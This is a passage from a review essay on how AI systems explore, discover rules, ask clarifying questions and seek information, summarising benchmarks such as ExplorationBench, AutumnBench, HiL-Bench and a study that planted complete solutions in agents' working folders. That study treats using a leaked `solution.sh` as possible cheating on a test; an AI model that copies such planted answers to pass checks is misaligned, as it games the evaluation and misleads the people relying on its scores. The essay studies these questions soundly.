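One possible reason it helped there is that a system that designs a probe starts from the question the probe is meant to answer. In a replay, the system has to infer that question from the program, and the next probe may not address what the system has just failed to understand. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

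### Finding a rule and using it

Giving a system the complete rules shows how much of the difficulty lies in discovering them. These are the medians for the ten systems.

| What the system had | Programming world | Logic world |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 2.4% | 44.3% |
| Its own exploration, average of three runs | 43.0% | 69.3% |
| Its own exploration, best run | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| The complete rules, without exploring | 53.1% | 98.1% |
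| Its best run, then the complete rules | 74.3% | 97.2% |

In the logic world, systems that are given the rules solve nearly every task, so systems that fail after exploring mostly fail because they didn't discover the rules. In the programming world, the typical system fails nearly half the tasks even when it is given the rules. In 26 of 30 programming runs, systems that explored before receiving the rules beat systems that only received the rules, by a median of 14.5 points. Exploring may have helped them understand the rules better, or it may just have given them practice in writing programs in a strange language. An evaluator could test this by giving some systems the rules first and then letting them practise.

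The systems' own statements of the rules point to the same difficulty. Systems failed 26.6% of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule, and solved 34.6% of the tasks for which their statement of a rule was missing or wrong. An evaluator who relied on stated rules would therefore overestimate some systems and underestimate others.

Two runs by Kimi K3 illustrate both errors. Inside a function, the language combines numbers with 53 instead of 27, and 69 of the 70 tasks depend on this. One task was to write a function that returns the last item of a list. In one run, the system wrote `PLUCK(lst, 27)`, which would have been right outside a function but crashed inside one. It had stated the rule about 53 at the start and then dropped it. By the end it stated 22 other rules correctly, and it scored 5.7%. In the other run, it wrote `PLUCK(lst, 53)` and finished with 79.0%.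 It was scoring 81.0% before it first stated the rule.

These two runs are 73.3 points apart, the largest difference between runs of one system. Differences in effort don't explain the gap, because every run in the programming world used at least 45 of its 48 calls. Chance in answering the tasks doesn't explain it either, because repeated answers at the same point varied far less. In the logic world, runs differed by up to 20.9 points. Three runs are too few to measure this variation accurately, but they show that a single run can be very misleading.

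More exploration can also make a system worse. In the logic world, Gemini 3.8 Flash learned that a proof could use each premise only once, and correctly declined to prove a theorem for that reason. It later learned that copying a premise gets round the limit. Copying works only for simple premises, but the system used it on compound ones too, and its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.3% in one round.

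### Exploring before the task arrives

The systems in *ExplorationBench* had a fixed number of rounds, and nearly all of them used every call. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, left the decision about when to stop to the explorer. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. The player first explores without any reward or goal and can reset the world at any time. When it decides that it has seen enough, it moves on to one of three kinds of task:

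- choosing, from six options, what is behind the hidden part of a picture
- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets

Because the task changes, a player can't prepare by memorising a winning sequence. It needs a model of the world that it can use to answer questions it has not yet seen. Players could still explore with some purpose, because they knew which kind of task was coming, though not its details.

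People did better than all five models on all three kinds of task. The models, which include o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025, so this result can't be used to judge the leading models of late 2026. The human standard was also demanding, because for each problem the researchers took the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores but gave each model one attempt.

The record of how people and models explored is more useful. Resets made up about 12.5% of people's actions, counting each distinct action once, while resets and waiting combined made up less than 7% of the models' actions. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means the same sequence, the overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

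Repeating a sequence of actions with one change is a controlled experiment, because any new result probably comes from the change. A player who never resets has to compare actions taken in different circumstances. The figures for waiting are less informative than those for resets, because the human version ran in real time and recorded every pause as a choice to wait, while the models had no time limit between moves.

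AutumnBench never gives models evidence that someone else gathered, so a low score may come from poor probes or poor conclusions. The models' written reasoning suggests that both occur. Some models wrote that a picture in the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but still answered by the rule. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could show whether resets cause better learning. To separate poor probes from poor conclusions, one could give a model the full record of a person's exploration and see how much its score rises.

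Ying and colleagues, whose criteria for new games AutumnBench follows, argue that evaluators should measure the process of adaptation as well as the final raw score. The figures on resets measure this process in a system's choice of actions. The repeated tests in *ExplorationBench* show when the system's knowledge of each rule appears and when it disappears again.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

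Models can do poorly even when they are given all the information they need, which suggests that choosing experiments is not their main difficulty. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from material they are given. Experts wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that models would not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on it. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1%.

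These scores date from February 2026, before the current generation of models, and the marking was very strict. An answer had to meet every one of its criteria, which averaged 16.6 per task. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failures involved a formatting error, which has little to do with learning.

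Most of the criteria also required little inference. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the criteria it examined to the task or the material. It traced 71.6% to explicit statements and only 2.0% to examples from which the model had to infer the rule. Failures could therefore come mainly from overlooking or misapplying something the model had read.

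One category required models to find patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment. The average score there was 11.8%, about six points lower than elsewhere. Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering a law is harder than applying a stated one, but their detailed results don't fit this well. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored higher on the tasks with experimental data than they did overall, with GPT-5.1 reaching 31.1%. Tasks with observational data or simulated environments brought the average down. This category also had the longest inputs, and all the models did worse as input length increased.

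The results show that supplying the evidence doesn't make learning easy. They can't show how much exploration adds, because the tasks, models and marking differ from those in tests of exploration. Measuring that requires a comparison within the same world, like the one between free exploration and replays.

### Discovering scientific laws

Tests of scientific discovery usually let the system choose its experiments, and many add random errors, which both invented worlds in *ExplorationBench* lack. A well-known example is NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes as 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In each task, the system has to recover the equation for an altered law, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reached about 30% on NewtonBench's complex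 tasks and that even slight random errors halved their performance.

Wiemann and colleagues object that such tests tell the system which quantities matter. The laws of their own 22 simulated worlds may involve invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. The system chooses the starting position, speed and charge of each particle it releases, and receives noisy measurements of the particles' paths. To pass, it has to predict new paths accurately and explain the law in words.

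Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed fewer, 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% within five, but it made more accurate predictions, so a score for prediction alone would have ranked it above Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while those of Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

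Another version of the test used random starting positions for the particles. Both leading models did better with their own experiments, while the open models did about equally well either way. Unlike a replay, this comparison changes the evidence as well as who chose it, so the leading models' advantage may come entirely from better data. The open models may choose experiments no better than chance, or they may be unable to learn much from any data, in which case choosing better experiments wouldn't help them. None of them passed even a tenth of the worlds within five attempts.

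In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 118 problems from published research to separate memory from discovery. For each problem, they added new terms to a published equation and built a simulator based on the modified equation. A system starts without data, chooses which measurements to take and tries to recover the whole modified equation.

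The researchers also checked which of the published equations models could write down from memory. The models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time when every model remembered the equation, and 61% of the time when none did. They recovered the complete new law 12% to 13% of the time in both cases. These are averages over 14 models, some of them weak. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the complete laws and did almost as well on the equations that no model remembered, so its success owes little to recall.

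In a second version, the system receives real data and proposes a law to fit them. Huang and colleagues found that systems can also fail here by submitting a worse law than the best one they tried. GPT-5.4-mini often did this, and its average loss was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A system that submits a weak law may therefore have already found a good one.

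In all of these tests, the system is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a control, a room in which three balls obey ordinary physics and a grey tile does nothing. Each of the fourteen other scenes changes one law. A system that expects a changed law may invent one for the ordinary room, and a test with only changed scenes would not catch this.

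### Is exploration one ability?

*ExplorationBench* seems to show that a system that explores well in one environment doesn't necessarily explore well in others, which would make a test of exploration much less valuable. The correlation between the systems' ranks in its two worlds was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for third place in the programming world and came last in the logic world, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from last place to sixth.

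The low correlation of 0.35 depends heavily on ranking systems by their best run. Ranking them by the average of their three runs raises it to about 0.73. Gemini's best run in the programming world scored 79.0% and its worst 6.2%, so its third place reflects a success it couldn't repeat reliably. In the logic world, eight of the ten systems scored within about seven points of each other, so a small change in score can move a system several places. And with only ten systems, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. This evidence is too weak to show that exploration is several separate abilities.

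A high correlation between gathering evidence and using it wouldn't show that they are a single ability, because stronger models tend to do better at most things. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 across models between fitting a law to supplied data and recovering a hidden law through measurements the model chose. Their models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6, a range wide enough to produce a high correlation between almost any two difficult tests. Within GPT-6, the correlation between the two scores across problems was only 0.06, so its score on a problem in one form barely predicted its score in the other. The two forms are scored differently, which may partly explain the low correlation.

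Final scores are the wrong thing to correlate across worlds, because they depend on different skills. Scores in the programming world depend mostly on how well a system uses the rules, and scores in the logic world on how well it discovers them. A system could choose probes equally well in both and still rank very differently. A better measure would be how much more each system achieves with probes it chooses than with a common set it is given. If the systems that gained most in one world also gained most in others, that would be evidence of a general ability to explore, beyond general competence. The logic world is of little use for this comparison so far, because systems gained almost nothing there from choosing their own probes.

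Until someone makes that comparison across many environments, a good score is evidence only about exploration in environments like the one tested. This weakens the case for treating inquiry as a sign of agency in general, since behavior that appears in one environment but not another may reflect the environment more than the agent. It does much less to weaken the modest claim that exploration is worth measuring. An evaluator who wants to know how a system will cope in a laboratory can test it in several simulated laboratories, run it many times in each, and report the average along with the best run.

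## Whether agents seek and use information in ordinary work

Ordinary work seldom requires an agent to investigate the odd things it comes across, so whether it does depends on its propensity to investigate as well as its capability. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving something very useful where agents would see it and recording whether they opened it.

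### Answers left in plain view

The researchers took three existing tests and added a complete solution to every task. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data and administering a system. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs. In AppWorld, agents manage everyday things such as email and notes by typing commands to simulated apps. For the first two, the researchers put the solution in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

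A run counted as a discovery if the solution appeared in the output the agent received. It also counted as a use if the agent then issued a command that named the solution. The ranges below cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained on terminal tasks.

| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
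|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The planted solutions therefore helped much less than they could have. They raised gpt-oss-120b's solve rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is clearly true on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, the percentages in the last column include runs in which the agent never saw the file. In the runs where the agent did see it, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%.

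The instructions also differed between the tests. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs with this prompt and 23% with one that didn't mention exploring. The higher figure therefore partly reflects obedience to the instruction, although the agent still often left the file unopened. In AppWorld, the prompt told agents to run the help command that listed the solution, which explains why nearly all of them saw it.

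### Tools, reasoning and training

Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solutions. In one harness on SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 16.0% of runs when it had only a command line and in 8.4% when it also had the editor. Use also fell with a different harness and a different model, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers suggest that agents with an editor go straight to editing instead of looking around first.

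With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often on Terminal-Bench, rising from 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting to 37% at its highest. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any setting.

Engländer and colleagues also argue that making agents more curious improves their ordinary work. Their results with prompts support this, because the instruction to investigate every file gave the best scores on Terminal-Bench even without planted solutions. But their results with tools don't, because the editor made agents less likely to use the solutions but better at fixing bugs, whether or not there was a solution to find. An agent with good tools and a routine that works may have less to gain from exploring.

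Training on a narrow set of tasks also made agents less likely to use planted solutions than training on a broader set. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld solved more tasks per attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (3.7% against 6.3%). The researchers also tried three ways of training models to notice the unexpected, such as removing files partway through a task and putting them back. None made agents use the solutions more.

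### Inattention or good conduct

An agent might be right not to use a planted answer, since a file called `solution.sh` could be a trap and copying from it could be cheating. The prompts also included an instruction to complete the task "all by yourself", which an agent might take as a reason not to copy.

To check, the researchers had a language model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw a solution it did not use. The language model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases for any model and test. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 96% of the unused solutions went unmentioned. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution about half the time but usually gave no reason for leaving it. In one AppWorld run, it listed "solution" among the available apps, then went on to read about the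 phone app.

This makes deliberate suspicion unlikely, but a model may not write down every consideration that affects what it does. An agent trained not to exploit leaked answers might pass over one without comment. Asking agents to reflect when they first saw the file raised use on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%, and telling them to run it raised use to 95%. The agents were therefore able to use the solution, but these results don't establish why they left it alone, because an instruction to run a file also gives permission to run it.

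Changing the file's name provides better evidence. If agents were avoiding what looked like an answer key, they should have been more willing to open a file called `README.md`, which programmers expect to read. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs with that name, almost exactly as often as before the change. Inattention therefore seems the better explanation there. However, the study has no human comparison, and a contractor who found a finished answer in a client's folder might also hesitate to use it.

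A fairer test would plant useful information that doesn't look like a way to cheat, such as a note that the customer database has moved. An agent that left `solution.sh` alone out of scruple would still read the note, while an inattentive agent would miss both.

### Measuring a block on the way to building a tower

In the tower-building experiment by Everitt and colleagues, models often stopped measuring blocks too soon, even though measuring a block twice was clearly legitimate. To score each model, the researchers simulated the towers it would have built if it had used its full measuring skill.

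1. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements, averaged them and answered 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm, so the error was −0.20 cm. They repeated this to build up a collection of errors.
2. They took the true heights of the blocks from a tower-building run and added an error from the collection to each. This gave the estimates that the model might have reached if it had measured as carefully as it did in the single-block task.
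3. They picked the two blocks with the highest estimates and added up their true heights.
4. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also averaged the heights of towers made from random pairs.

Suppose that three blocks are really 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm high, so the best tower is 17.5 cm. If the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 cm, the estimates are 8.8, 8.1 and 8.3 cm. It therefore picks the first and third blocks, which make a tower of 17.0 cm. Even a model using all its skill will sometimes make this mistake. Suppose that the simulation picks the best pair 90% of the time and this pair the other 10%, for an average of 17.45 cm. Random pairs average 17.0 cm. If the model's own towers average 17.25 cm, its score is

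(17.25 − 17.0) / (17.45 − 17.0) = 0.56

It has achieved a little over half of the improvement on chance that its measuring skill allows.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Like the agents that mentioned `solution.sh` and moved on, it had enough information to see that there was more to find out.

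The longer conversation doesn't fully explain the drop. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Some skills also declined more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out a building plan as well within the larger task as they did as a separate task, but they got worse at measuring. GPT-4o was almost perfect at carrying out a plan as a separate task, but it did no better than the other models in the larger task.

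Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but still left it far short of its full ability. A goal that competes with accuracy may explain the gap. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which could lead a model to stop measuring early. If so, the gap reflects how a model balances the value of information against the time needed to get it, and a user who wants quick results may prefer the same balance.

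### Asking the person who knows

Sometimes an agent can get a missing fact only by asking a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 tasks. In one database task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing without being told how short a stop must be to count as quick. The agent can ask questions of a simulated person, played by a language model. If a question is about one of the gaps recorded for that task, the model supplies the missing fact. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

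Each model had three attempts at a task. The table gives the share of tasks that it solved at least once.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
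| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops make the models look worse at asking than they were, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, it would fill all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Opus's actual result. The share of gaps filled better measures how well the models judged when to ask, and it was still low, ranging from 14% to 61% on database tasks and from 24% to 36% on software tasks.

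Agents also had to explore to know what to ask. When Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks and ask questions but couldn't look at the databases, it filled only 11% of the gaps. An agent can't tell that "quick" needs a definition until it has searched the available material and found none.

Models may recognise that they lack information and still not ask for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models said yes 60% to 80% of the time when asked whether such questions were ambiguous, but when they were simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may just be a habit of answering yes.

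In the conversations examined in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working on a task together also seldom asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They acted on a guess, while language models sometimes asked. A guess is often reasonable if a mistake is easy to correct, so counting an agent's questions isn't enough to judge whether it is managing its ignorance well.

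Agents that ask more questions don't always ask better ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that generates questions wherever sample programs behave differently produces many unnecessary ones. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they told vague instructions from clear ones.

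Developers can train this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and filling gaps. It improved at both and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask useful questions that people could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures how well coding agents clarify critical details with a simulated client, but it doesn't test whether they would ask unprompted because the instructions require them to.

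### Searching more without learning more

An agent that doesn't ask may search more widely instead. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search for documents and write long reports from them. The researchers removed details such as a time period, a technical term or a preference about the answer from complete research questions. The agents' reports then met fewer of the original requirements, but the sources they cited supported their claims as well as before.

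With the vaguest questions, all three agents changed direction more often and retrieved more documents they had not seen. But the new words in their searches were no more likely to come from documents they had read, and for two of the agents they were less likely to. The agents would therefore score higher on a measure of novelty even though they made no more use of what they found.

Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, which may be understandable. One original question asked which countries had widely adopted home delivery of HIV medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without the mention of the pandemic, the question is still clear, and an agent cannot know that the user meant a shorter period. The missing facts in the database and software tasks are better evidence, because Trinh and colleagues checked that agents could hardly ever succeed without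 them.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) centers on the difference between searching widely and investigating. It argues that today's language-model agents explore "stochastically", by varying what they try, and aren't curious. It describes a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what they will teach it, and retains what it learns beyond the current input. An open-ended curious agent also decides what to investigate. For example, an agent studying a new material explores stochastically if it tests many ideas in an arbitrary order, and curiously if it runs the experiment on which its rival hypotheses disagree most.

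Their third condition, choosing actions in order to learn from them, is the most useful for interpreting these studies, and wandering searches don't meet it. The requirement to retain what was learned is harder to justify, because a person who forgets everything overnight could still spend the afternoon investigating something out of curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues also define curiosity by how a system works rather than how it behaves. They accept that where outsiders can't inspect the relevant computation, the right conclusion is that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated, rather than that the system lacks it.

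These studies gave every agent a task, so they provide little evidence about what an agent would choose to investigate for its own sake. None gave an agent free time, as psychologists did when they gave preschoolers a toy and a minute to play.

### Agents at work

Records of deployed agents come from real use rather than tests with planted files and simulated clients. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research search service over six months in 2025. On average, 54% of the new words in a search had already appeared in documents retrieved earlier in the session. This suggests many agents use what they find to decide what to look for next. But agents looking up facts often repeated nearly the same search, and did so more as a session went on.

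Both findings have other explanations. An agent might have used a word from a document even if it hadn't read the document. A search may be repeated because the model had no memory of the earlier attempt, the harness retried automatically or the designer wanted a second opinion. The logs don't record which model sent a request, or what instructions and memory it had. Wen and colleagues used the same measure of borrowed words in an experiment where they knew these things and changed only the question, so they could attribute the difference to the missing details.

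Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Common reasons for stopping work were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

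This looks more encouraging than the experiments but doesn't contradict them, because an agent can ask twice as many questions on hard tasks and still miss most of the ones it needs to ask. The records show the questions Claude Code asked, but not the times it should have asked and didn't. Trinh and colleagues could count both because they created the gaps in their experiment themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. The company also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the pattern may reflect that training more than any general tendency to investigate.

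Like the games and laboratory tasks, the field evidence shows that getting information and using it are different problems. Agents saw planted solutions without opening them, much as earlier models learned what a key did in a game without working out what it was for. It is less clear whether the models that now play those games as well as people also notice useful things that nobody asked them to look for. The planted-solution study used older or less capable models, and the best game-playing models of late 2026 might do much better. But they might also open the planted files less often, if their developers have trained them not to use leaked answers.

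Even for a single model, test results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and argues that agents undermine the assumptions that connect test results to behaviour in service. An agent may acquire new tools after testing, and one that keeps memories is no longer exactly the system that evaluators tested. The file editor that made agents less likely to open a planted solution is a small example of how tools can change behaviour. The paper argues that evaluators can still support narrower claims about defined conditions, and that some evidence can only come from monitoring agents in use.

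Monitoring alone can't show why an agent investigated something, because users give different agents different tasks and instructions. With its customers' consent, a company could learn more by running an experiment in real work. It could take otherwise identical jobs containing a harmless discrepancy, explain the discrepancy in a random half of them, and compare how often agents investigated in each half. Psychologists did the same when they showed only some infants the hole in the wall.
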